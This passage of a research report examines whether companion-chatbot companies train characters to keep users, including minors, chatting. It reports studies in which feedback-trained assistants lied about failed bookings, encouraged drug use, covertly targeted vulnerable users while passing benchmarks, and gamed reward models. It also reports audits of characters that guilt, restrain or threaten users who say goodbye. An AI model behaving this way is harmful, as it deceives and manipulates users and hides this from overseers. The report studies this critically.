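| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% gain would raise that to 13. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points. The retry label therefore probably raised retention more than the continuation label, but the difference between the retry and combined labels could be due to chance.

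The label that lengthened chats the most therefore improved retention the least. According to the paper's abstract, an increase of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" a retention gain of more than 30%, but the version with that retention gain lengthened conversations by only 17% in the same test. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings, the maximum, lengthened conversations by about 1%, which is within the margin of error. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the ratings may have carried too little information.

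Irvine and colleagues do not report on users' welfare or age, or describe how the selected replies differed from the rejected ones. The longer chats might have come from better stories or from characters that begged people to stay. Retries fell by about 8% with all three reward models in the 30-day test, which suggests that users also liked the replies a little more and is consistent with the demand view. The paper still has placeholders such as "X%" for some results, so its smaller differences deserve some caution.

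Generating sixteen candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14%, but Irvine and colleagues stayed with four because of the expense and the delay. One extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%. A company that trains its characters to keep people writing may also still charge them to continue. Chai allowed free users only 70 messages a day, and enough people used all 70 in one conversation to produce a visible spike in the data.

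### What companies have published since

Chai went on using engagement to choose its models. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three small models take turns at random within a conversation and compared this mixture with OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. The mixture did better on both retention and engagement, measured as the average time per visiting user. Lu and colleagues describe retention as the industry standard but engagement as "the main objective function", reasoning that good conversations are likely to keep people captivated for longer. Critics dispute this assumption, and the comparison could not test it.

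CHAI's website connects the training to income. Its *Applied Research* page credits only improvements in the company's AI with raising "metrics such as monetization and engagement", and its *AI Post Training* page describes a development cycle "optimizing for user retention". Neither phrase shows which replies bring in money. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) lists content safeguards, a stable and robust system, and operational transparency as its three areas of protection. A content filter can stop a sexual or violent reply, but it would probably let through a reply in which a dragon character pleads with a child not to leave.

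Meta has published a fuller account of the loop in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of the language model behind characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The last eight were released to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. The team's stated goal was engagement. They measured its breadth, roughly how regularly people used the characters, and its depth, the amount of use among those who used them at all.

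At Meta, trained annotators produced the main score by comparing pairs of replies and choosing the more engaging one. Models also predicted what real users would do, including whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues found these behavioural signals noisy and used only two, continuation and thumbs-up, to select training examples. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of the eight public versions increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth.

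The characters' writing also changed over the 15 versions. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Needless refusals in samples of user traffic fell from more than 20% to under 5%. Many users would welcome these changes. Meta was also changing its safety data, its instructions to annotators and the characters' ability to send pictures, so nobody can say how much of the shift came from rewarding engagement. The main measures that Nie and colleagues list for replies include emojis, length and sentiment, but not whether characters make users feel guilty or resist their goodbyes.

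The reward model trained on user traffic scored the twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's about 71% of the time, yet depth of engagement among real users fell by 2.9%. Emoji use also spiked. The language model had learned to write replies that the reward model scored highly but that did not engage users more. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning. This limit protects the accuracy of the engagement measure, but it would not stop a character from keeping people writing by making them feel guilty.

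### Training on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings affects a chatbot's behaviour. Language models played the users and rated the replies in place of real people, and the researchers repeatedly retrained a safety-trained assistant on the results.

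The researchers tested four situations, and the assistant's behaviour changed in each within a few rounds of training. In therapy-like chats where users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, it encouraged the drug use. When a booking tool failed without the user's knowledge, it claimed that the booking had succeeded. It left out the risks when users were unsure whether to try something risky, and it agreed with extreme opinions in conversations about political questions. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

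In the therapy-like chats, Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users reward sound advice. Only a minority, whose background information implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage them while still giving the other 98% sound advice. Treating all users the same way loses points with one group or the other, so an assistant scores highest if it can tell them apart. The effect persisted when the text no longer stated that these users were gullible.

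This targeting is hard to detect. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after the harmful training, and in the 2% case they did not change. Averaging over all users would also hide the problem.

The researchers wrote the simulated users' tastes themselves, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist, not how common they are. The conversations were only one or two turns long, and training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to produce more harm. The assistant also had no persistent persona and was rewarded through ratings, so the result applies to clingy characters only by analogy.

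A milder version of the same thing happened in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. After OpenAI updated its underlying model, GPT-4o, in late April 2025, the chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish tests of each change separately.

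Before the release, the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, and it generally scored well on OpenAI's other evaluations. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It changed the system instructions that Sunday night and began a full rollback the next day. The episode shows that ordinary product testing can lead a company to release a more flattering model, but it is not evidence that OpenAI wanted flattery, since ChatGPT is a general assistant and the company presented the episode as a mistake.

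Training on a different signal can make a character end conversations too readily rather than cling to the user. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test of a chatbot trained to attract "love" reactions, with at least a million prompts for each of three versions. The reactions became more frequent, especially in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But the most heavily trained version also started ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to leave a heart on a warm goodbye. "Training for engagement" is therefore too loose a description, since the same kind of feedback loop can produce either behaviour.

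Models can also learn to flatter without any data from users. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to be warm also made them more sycophantic. Warmth is much of what companion apps sell, so some of their characters' flattery may come from making them warm, and would remain if the companies stopped measuring engagement.

### Ways to reduce the effect

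Williams and colleagues tried to make the assistant safer by filling up to 75% of the training data with examples from safety datasets. It remained almost as harmful in the therapy-like chats but did better on the benchmarks, which could falsely reassure a company. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking users out of the trip.

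Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health support chatbot called Ash, changed the reward itself. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict many things a user might do next, such as come back within a week, express an insight, complain, or give a bored reply. They combined these predictions into a single score, adding those for outcomes they wanted and subtracting the rest.

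In simulated conversations, rewarding users' agreement produced more agreement, but users wrote shorter messages and showed less insight. Rewarding long messages from users drew out distress and rumination. A broader reward combining 26 predictions raised predicted retention and left signs of distress roughly unchanged. It still rewards agreement and penalises disagreement, so it weakens the incentive to flatter but doesn't remove it.

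A score that works for choosing among replies may still be unsafe to train on. When Zhu and colleagues used this combined score to choose among existing replies, the chatbot behaved reasonably. But when they used reinforcement learning to train the model to maximise the score, its replies grew from 116 to 253 words with little added content, and more users gave disengaged answers.

As a remedy, OpenAI promised to change its release process so that problems with a model's personality or behaviour can block a release even when A/B test results look good. How well that works depends on whether the company keeps its promise when a flattering version is also popular.

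### When behaviour misreports what people want

Continuation labels, ratings and A/B tests all treat what people do as evidence of what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) work out mathematically what happens when that assumption is wrong. In their example, a party guest finishes a bowl of crisps while hoping that the host won't refill it, but a host who goes by the empty bowl will bring more.

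Kleinberg and colleagues model streams of posts or videos, but their model also applies to messages from a character. In it, a user has a considered preference and an impulse. Each message is worth v while the user still wants to be there, and whatever they would otherwise be doing, such as sleeping, is worth W per message. After each message, the user's considered preference is to continue with probability q. With probability p, a message triggers the impulse, which makes the user go on whether or not they still want to. The researchers call p the content's "moreishness".

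The part of the session that the user wants lasts 1/(1 − q) messages on average. Impulse then adds p/(1 − p) messages, which are worth nothing to the user and cost W each. For someone who visits, this gives:

- expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the user wants ten messages and gains 1 from each. The company then makes its character better at leaving the user wanting another message, and changes nothing else.

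| Moreishness (p) | Average session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| about 0.91 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0, because the user stays away |

Sessions get longer as the user becomes worse off, until the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net value of zero. If the company instead leaves p at 0 and raises q to 0.95 by telling better stories, sessions again average 20 messages, but the user gains 20. An A/B test that records only session length would give both versions the same score.

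The company in this model wants its users to be happy, and its only mistake is to assume that what they do shows what they prefer. A charity that tuned a free chatbot on session length could therefore make the same mistake, though revenue gives a company a reason not to correct it.

### Whether retention corrects the problem

Defenders of the industry can reply that session length is the wrong measure and that sensible companies look at whether people come back. Users leave products that make them miserable, so a company that depends on renewals has a reason to avoid clingy characters. OpenAI made a similar argument after an update made its model flatter users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

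The model supports this only in part. Users quit when the character becomes too moreish, but only once their net value has fallen below zero. At a moreishness of 0.9, they get a tenth of the original benefit and keep coming back. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that people can predict how a visit will go. A user who believes that p is 0.8 when it is really 0.95 expects a net value of 6 but gets −9, with sessions of 29 messages. Retention stays very high until such users learn that their estimate is wrong.

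Evidence is mixed on whether long sessions and frequent returns go together. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, and found that the people with the longest conversations had fewer conversations. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a study of a recommendation system, found that people came back sooner after longer sessions. Both results are correlations, and only the Zo study involved anything like a character.

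Slingshot's live experiment is better evidence, and it supports the industry's reply. It indicates that a company can improve retention without making people talk for longer. Zhu and colleagues gave about 6,700 users the version trained on the combined score and gave a similar number the existing version. After three weeks, the share who returned within seven days was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new version. Sessions with it were 19% shorter, and total time in the app was about the same. Its users also expressed more positive emotion and more insight, with no detectable change in distress.

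Training for flattery might have worked nearly as well. In the simulations, rewarding agreement alone produced 95% of the gain in predicted retention that the combined score did. Zhu and colleagues warn that their predictor can rank versions but not measure the size of a difference, so the 95% shows only that the two results were close. Still, if sycophancy reliably reduced retention, rewarding agreement should have ranked near the bottom, but it ranked above several alternatives, including a reward based on predicted returns alone.

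Retention takes a long time to measure, so Chai normally ran the 30-day test only on versions that had already beaten the previous best on conversation length. Slingshot's version had shorter sessions, so it would probably have failed that first comparison. Meta's tests lasted a week, which is too short to detect users who get fed up and quit after a month.

### What this implies for minors

None of these results separates minors from adults, and Williams and colleagues used simulated users, so any conclusion about children is an inference. The training loop does not depend on users' ages. If the logs include minors' conversations, their responses help determine which chatbot replies are rewarded, and the resulting model serves everyone. If children also respond more strongly than adults to guilt or declarations of love, the reward model will score replies that use them higher than it would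 have if trained on adults' data.

The 2% result suggests a more worrying possibility, that a model could treat children differently without being told their ages. Children mention homework, teachers and bedtimes in their messages, and a reward model that is given the conversation could learn that a certain kind of plea keeps users chatting after they use such words. Nobody has shown this in a product. It would also require children to respond differently from adults in a consistent way, and their behaviour may be a poor guide to what keeps them chatting, because a parent or the start of a lesson often ends the chat.

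In the inconsistent-preference model, users leave a bad product because they foresee that a visit will make them worse off. A 13-year-old who is new to these apps may foresee this less well than an adult and so stay with a harmful character for longer. Retention would then protect children less than it protects adults. This is plausible, but none of these experiments measured it.

A company could use its existing logs to compare how declared minors and adults responded to the same kinds of reply, including whether they came back the following week. This would not require exposing any child to a deliberately clingy character. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI tracks usage by age group, so at least one company may already have had the data for this comparison.

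## What audits and user studies find in commercial companion apps

Experiments on training show how a company could create a clingy character without intending to. To find out whether people meet such characters in commercial apps, researchers have tested the apps from outside and questioned their users. Proving that companies manipulate users for money would require evidence that manipulative behaviour exists in the apps, that it makes people use them more, and that companies designed it to earn money. Audits have established that the behaviour exists. Experiments show that it prolongs chats, though only among adults and only by a minute or two. There is good evidence that companies designed shops and subscription screens to manipulate users for money, but little that they designed characters' messages for that purpose.

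### How characters reply to a goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied what happens when a user says goodbye to a chatbot. In Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), De Freitas calls a goodbye "a voluntary signal that you’re about to leave the app", which a company that earns money from engagement is tempted to exploit. The researchers first found that between 11% and 20% of users said goodbye, depending on the data set, and that on some apps more than half did so after long conversations.

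They then held 200 conversations on each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, a mental health and wellness app. After four exchanges with a character, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", picked at random from a prepared list, and saved the reply. They used a new account or a fresh conversation for each test so that the app's memory of earlier chats could not affect the result. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they picked characters at random from the popular ones on screen. Two people independently judged whether each reply was manipulative, and they almost always agreed.

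On the five apps other than Flourish, 374 of 1,000 replies to goodbyes, or 37%, were manipulative. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish produced none in 200 conversations. A later summary in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) gives the share as "over one-third". Most people leave without saying goodbye, so perhaps 4% to 7% of departures lead to a manipulative reply, assuming that ordinary users get the same replies as the researchers did.

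About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the character would suffer, demanded an answer, or hinted that the user would miss something by leaving. Some described the character physically holding the user back, and a few ignored the user's goodbye.

Rauh and colleagues sent a blunter message to the characters on their five apps, saying they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them not to go and wrote that it would miss them deeply. Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?", and Replika's asked what was making them want to cancel. HiWaifu's character made them feel slightly guilty but then walked away, while Paradot's sent only a picture of itself with a blank expression. Because the test used one message per app, it shows that such replies occur but not how often.

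Both audits captured new users' first encounters with a character. Chen and Hiniker studied relationships that had lasted between one month and two years. They interviewed 16 participants, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chat logs. The companions ended nearly every message with a question, so the conversation had no natural stopping point. Several demanded reassurance. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, even after she repeatedly told him she did. Another woman told her companion that she had a boyfriend, and later received notifications asking why she was with someone else. A third had decided to delete the app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything".

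The worst case was on Character.AI, where a companion threatened to kill himself if the user left. These accounts show how extreme such behaviour can be, but not how common it is. The researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, partly by approaching people who had already posted about their experiences, and participants chose which excerpts to share.

### Whether these replies keep people talking

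De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments on how manipulative farewells affect people. In the main experiment, they built a companion called Jessie on OpenAI's GPT-4 and paid 1,161 adults, aged 42 on average, to chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit, assigned at random. Participants could press a button to end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes.

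In a separate experiment, 1,137 US adults read a similar exchange from an invented app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table covers both experiments and the audit.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | not applicable | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
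| "One more thing" before you go | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Hurt at being left | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

Some replies in the audit used more than one tactic, and another 3% ignored the goodbye, which the experiments did not test.

All five lines kept people in the chat longer than the neutral farewell. Jessie's remark that it wanted to say one more thing had the largest effect, and it produced the widely quoted finding that manipulation increases engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure is so large partly because people wrote almost nothing after the neutral farewell. In absolute terms, the line added a little over three messages and about 80 seconds.

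Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had written back, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of participants replied politely, 31% were curious and 15% objected. A few reassured Jessie or offered to come back later in the evening.

Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity explained part of the effect of "one more thing". Anger explained some of the extra messages after every manipulative line, but none of the extra time, probably because people sent a quick retort and left. Guilt played no detectable part, which is unsurprising after 15 minutes with an unfamiliar companion, but it might matter much more after a year with the same one.

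Enjoyment did not explain why people kept chatting after saying goodbye, which counts against the view that characters merely give users what they want. In a further experiment with 1,160 US adults, people who were told there was "one more thing" expected no more fun from continuing than those who received a neutral farewell, but they were more curious (about 68 against 51 on a 100-point scale). The message worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of chat. According to the HBS AI Institute summary, curiosity keeps people chatting for less time once they sense that they are being manipulated.

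Companies also take a risk by using these lines. Restraint and displays of hurt made people much more inclined to stop using the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved to be sued. "One more thing" had none of these effects, although participants still rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that tactics people fail to notice are "particularly pernicious", and suggested that regulators decide which of them are acceptable.

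The ratings need some caution because participants judged a single exchange on an app they had never used, and nobody actually cancelled anything. Their opinion that a company should be liable also does not indicate what a court would decide. More importantly, the experiments did not follow users of real companion apps for weeks, so they show that manipulative farewells lengthen a visit but not whether such farewells bring people back the next day.

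### What heavy users blame

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. Of the 197 that mentioned symptoms, 55% described constant preoccupation, 32% described conflict with work or other activities, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. Researchers disagree about whether "addiction" is the right word. Because the sample included only people who reported a problem, it can't show how common the problem is.

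The largest group, with 125 entries, described people who had become absorbed in stories they made up with characters. Another 86 entries described a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, and 13 described compulsive searching for information. Shen and colleagues trace all three patterns to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with very little effort.

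That explanation is close to the demand view, and some details support it. Twenty-two entries cited customisation as a reason for heavy use, compared with 13 for the chatbot's agreeableness and 11 for emotional manipulation. Breaking the habit, often by deleting the app, helped in 13 cases and failed in 15, whereas hobbies and other outlets, such as writing or drawing, helped in 18 of 19. If stories written elsewhere can replace the app, much of the attraction probably lies in the stories. But people can only blame manipulation they notice, and in the goodbye experiments they barely held the most effective line against the company. Manipulation may therefore matter more than these posts suggest.

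### Selling through the relationship

Shops, prices and subscription screens show commercial intent more clearly than conversation does. Rauh and colleagues listed more than 130 companion apps and chose the five with the most users among those that focused on relationships and let users customise a character. They tested each app in three stages. A researcher first opened an account and created a character, then worked through every free feature, and finally bought virtual currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and followed the steps for cancelling. Two people independently annotated the recordings of the second and third stages, then compared notes.

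The audit counted 87 dark patterns in how the apps presented information. Some apps advertised features as free but put limits in the small print, and some made misleading claims about a character's abilities, such as "infinite" memory. Another 100 dark patterns concerned how the apps presented choices. More than half of these made one option much more prominent than another, typically with a large "subscribe" button and a small "X" to decline.

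A further 89 fitted neither group, including pop-up advertisements and rewards for inviting friends. Annotators disagreed about 12% of these, twice the average rate. In one case, they disagreed about whether it was a dark pattern for a character to express gratitude after the user bought something. The totals for each app were fairly close, from 50 on Nomi to 63 on Replika. They show that such designs are widespread, but they are a poor measure of harm because a badly placed button counts as much as a misleading price.

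All five apps use a virtual currency, which makes it harder to see how much real money an item costs and can leave users with small balances that they feel they should spend. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users currency for opening the app each day. Linky puts this daily reward on the subscription screen, so users who collect it also see the offers. Linky and Paradot also give users currency for turning on notifications. Linky sends dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and stopping them involves at least four settings on two screens.

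Linky also lets users spend its currency on random draws for cards of varying rarity, a type of loot box known as gacha. Rauh and colleagues describe this as an explicit gambling mechanism.

Other features tie the user's relationship with a character to payment. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign a level to the relationship, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". Paradot announces that a character is forming memories, then offers an upgrade when the user tries to read them. Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens and has it react happily when the user buys something for it. Scientific American reports that Replika also charges for some relationship statuses, including partner and spouse.

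In Briefly's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*, De Freitas argues that making a chatbot seem human has "all sorts of positive marketing consequences", since people are more likely to comply with requests from a chatbot they feel connected to. The audit by Rauh and colleagues is good evidence that companies designed these features to make money, but it did not measure whether any of them increased spending.

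One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study described a more direct link between a character's behaviour and a payment. When she argued with her AI boyfriend on an app called BIMOBIMO, he would angrily block her and she would have to win him back. The app gave her a limited number of free messages a day. Quarrels used them up quickly, and she then had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker see this as how a relationship-based deceptive pattern can earn money, because the user buys something in order to repair the relationship. The company clearly designed the message limit, but it is unknown whether it also designed the quarrels. The account comes from one user of one app.

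### Whether companies designed the clinging

The same uncertainty applies to manipulative farewells. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether such lines come from training, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning, or whether designers know how common they are. One possible source is the training loop that rewards replies for keeping users in the chat. Another is fiction. Language models learn from large amounts of text, which may well include novels, fan fiction and role-play in which lovers beg each other to stay, so a model told to play a devoted girlfriend may be writing what such characters tend to say.

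Several details fit the fiction explanation. The replies about physical restraint described an action between asterisks ("Grabs you by the arm"), as people do when they role-play in online chatrooms. Chen and Hiniker report that another user wrote the Character.AI companion that threatened suicide and based it on a book character with a mental illness. Six of their 16 participants had formed relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. One of them told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, so a plan to sell companionship is unlikely to explain that reply, though training on users' approval could still have encouraged it.

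The pattern across apps also gives some reason to doubt that companies deliberately tuned their farewells. Chai, which has published more than most about training for engagement, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five companion apps. The most common tactic, telling users that they were leaving too soon, was one of the least effective in the experiments. Displays of hurt were the second most common, although they gained the fewest messages and made people much less willing to keep using the app. A company that had tested these lines carefully would probably have used "one more thing" far more often. Displays of hurt might still work better on people who are already attached to a character, whom the experiments did not study.

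The extra messages would also be worth little by themselves. In the earlier advertising example, each message from a free user earned the company 0.02 cents after computing costs. Even the most effective farewell would bring in less than a tenth of a cent, or about 2 cents a month from someone who says goodbye every day. If such farewells raised monthly cancellations among subscribers from 20% to 21%, they would cost the company about $1.67 per subscriber. Manipulative farewells therefore make commercial sense mainly where users pay by the message, or where a longer visit makes them more likely to return or subscribe.

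Fiction can't be the whole explanation, however. Flourish produced no manipulative replies, so a company can evidently avoid them, though a wellness helper has little reason to play a jealous lover. Replika provides stronger evidence, because 31% of its farewells were manipulative even though its users don't choose from a marketplace of characters written by strangers and the researchers created a new profile for every conversation. Companies also decide which kinds of fiction to promote. Linky has a "Yandere" category, which Rauh and colleagues describe as veering into possessive, obsessive and violent relationships.

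The best evidence of deliberate design is fixed text in the apps, as opposed to text generated by a language model. When users try to delete a Character.AI account, a window warns them that they will lose, among other things, "the love that we shared", according to Shen and colleagues. Because the window is a standard part of the app, someone at the company must have written or approved this message, which puts emotional pressure on users as they try to leave. One Reddit user called it "weirdly manipulative". Rauh and colleagues likewise found that much of what made characters seem human came from the apps' interfaces. They attributed 67 of 171 examples to the interface and 84 to model-generated text or images, and could not separate the two in the other 20.

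### What can be inferred about minors

Nearly all of this evidence comes from adults. De Freitas and colleagues name adolescents as a priority for future research because they make up a large share of companion users and may be more vulnerable to emotional influence.

Minors have probably received the same kind of manipulative reply when they tried to say goodbye. These replies appeared after only four exchanges in new conversations, so they did not depend on a long history or an unusual request. When De Freitas and colleagues published their audit in 2025, Character.AI still allowed minors to have open-ended conversations. A 14-year-old who told a popular character there that it was time for bed could have received one of these replies, unless the company gave younger users a different version.

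Neither audit compared accounts registered to minors with accounts registered to adults. Researchers could make this comparison without involving children by opening accounts with different birthdates and sending the same prepared goodbyes from each. This would show whether companies adjust their characters for users who register as minors, but not what happens to children who give a false age.

How strongly children respond is harder to estimate. The most effective farewell worked by arousing curiosity, and did so after just five minutes of chat, so it would probably work on a child who had only just installed the app. Adults become less curious when they recognise the manipulation, which children may find harder to do.

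Some evidence comes from teenagers themselves. Shen and colleagues cite a study by Namvarpour and colleagues of posts on Character.AI's Reddit forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. These teenagers had mostly started using the app for emotional support or creative expression, and the researchers concluded that adolescents were increasingly likely to become overly attached to chatbots. Like the posts Shen and colleagues collected, these came from people who chose to write about their experience, so they show that some teenagers become attached, but not how many, or whether the app's design was the cause.

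## What company accounts and product changes show

Outsiders can document what a character writes, but the reasons for it are usually in private company records. Character.AI's bankruptcy has made some of these records public. According to them, the company was losing a lot of money and kept changing its models, limits and advertising to cut costs or raise income. Journalists have not reported anything from the records that shows the company tuning characters to keep children talking.

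The main document is a sworn declaration dated October 13, 2026, by Character.ai's chief executive, Colin Adams. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. Adams is also a senior managing director at Areté Partners, the company's proposed financial adviser, and the previous chief executive has left. He is therefore a good witness on revenue and costs, but probably a weaker one on why staff made characters behave as they did in 2023 or 2024.

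### From free growth to advertising

Investors funded Character.AI's early growth. In 2023 the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Futurism, the company and its investors promoted Character.AI as a "closed-loop" AI maker, in which users' conversations would improve the model and a better model would attract more users.

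The loop weakened in 2024, when Google rehired the two founders in a $2.7 billion deal and Character.AI began to give up building its own models. However, the company kept training its models on users' interactions, according to its own training disclosure, which Jones (2026) cites in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. The disclosure is good evidence that chats were used in training, but it doesn't show which replies the training rewarded.

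Monthly subscription revenue grew from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, which Adams attributes to "increased marketing and other efforts". Advertising began in mid-2025, and its monthly revenue grew faster, from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. In March 2026 the company signed an amended revenue-sharing and incentive agreement with a large advertising provider.

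| Monthly amount | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $13.8m (average) | $10m (average) | $7.0m (average, January to August) |
| Subscriptions | $0.6m (January) | not reported | $2.8m (August) |
| Advertising | none | $0.5m (July) | $2.5m (August) |
| All revenue | not reported | not reported | $5.3m (August) |
| Operating loss | not reported | not reported | $8m to $9m (August) |

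Press reports describe the revenue figures differently. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relies on reporting by 404 Media, describes $2.8 million and $5.3 million as peaks, while PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) says that monthly revenue exceeded $5.3 million. Rijo's account gives both amounts for August 2026, which reconciles the two reports. Revenue was still growing when it reached its highest level just before the bankruptcy, so a collapse in income did not cause the company's failure.

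According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Character.AI at first showed advertisements when users opened a chat or switched characters. Some users reported advertisements in the middle of conversations in October 2025, and many more did in February 2026. A moderator on the company's Discord server suggested that this was a bug. The next day, the company defended advertising in general, saying it helped pay for running the AI. Only the mid-chat advertisements would earn the company more from longer conversations, and it is unclear how long they lasted or whether the company meant to show them. Some users complained that a mid-chat advertisement had erased the message they were typing, which would make it harder to stay absorbed in a story.

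### How long people stayed

Adams states that active users spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on Character.AI. A previous chief executive, Karandeep Anand, had put the figure at 80 minutes, which The Decoder compares with 95 for TikTok and 70 for Instagram. The two Character.AI figures alone are not enough to conclude that time in the app rose by half once the company began selling advertisements.

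The figures can't support that claim. The declaration does not date the 120 minutes, and Garcia, the mother who sued the company over her son's death, had already cited public reports of more than two hours a day in her September 2025 Senate testimony (Garcia, 2025). Sherwood News reports much lower figures from the traffic-tracking firm Similarweb. Younger US users visited the website 26 times a month for about 18 minutes each time, or roughly 16 minutes a day. These figures exclude the mobile app, where those users may well spend more time.

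Estimates of the audience vary too. The declaration gives about 12 million monthly users, but other accounts from 2025 and 2026 give 20 million. Character.AI may have lost users or counted them differently.

### Taking open-ended chat away from minors

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) links the decision to lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children. *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) links it to pressure from lawmakers and reports that the company planned to limit minors' chat time until the change took effect.

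Before then, Character.AI had given minors a separate model, according to The Decoder. The company could therefore tune characters differently for different ages, at least for users who gave their real age. The Decoder presents the separate model as a response to lawsuits over harm to children, so the one documented use of this ability was protective.

The company's account records give some indication of how much business it gave up. They showed 21.6 million US accounts by March 13, 2025, of which more than 2.1 million, or just under 10%, had a declared age under 18. Kentucky's complaint cited these figures, as did a later notice that a coalition of states filed with the bankruptcy court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports the states' view that the true share was higher, since the company had no adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025 and probably recorded many minors as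 adults. The count also covers every account ever created, including abandoned ones.

The reported revenue figures cover all ages. If minors had made up a tenth of the business in August 2026, they would have brought in about $0.5 million a month and used about $0.7 million of computing. Teenagers probably subscribe less often than adults, which would widen that gap. On these assumptions, removing minors cost the company little and may have saved it money. Total revenue reached its highest reported level nine months after the removal. This also suggests that the company did not depend on declared minors, although it was selling many more advertisements by then.

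The removal is also weak evidence of how the company tuned characters. Tech Justice Law (2025), a campaign group, objected that the removal left in place the "underlying design features" that foster emotional dependence in users of any age. The group also asked how suddenly losing access might affect young people who had become attached. The states say the restriction does not apply to a feature called Stories.

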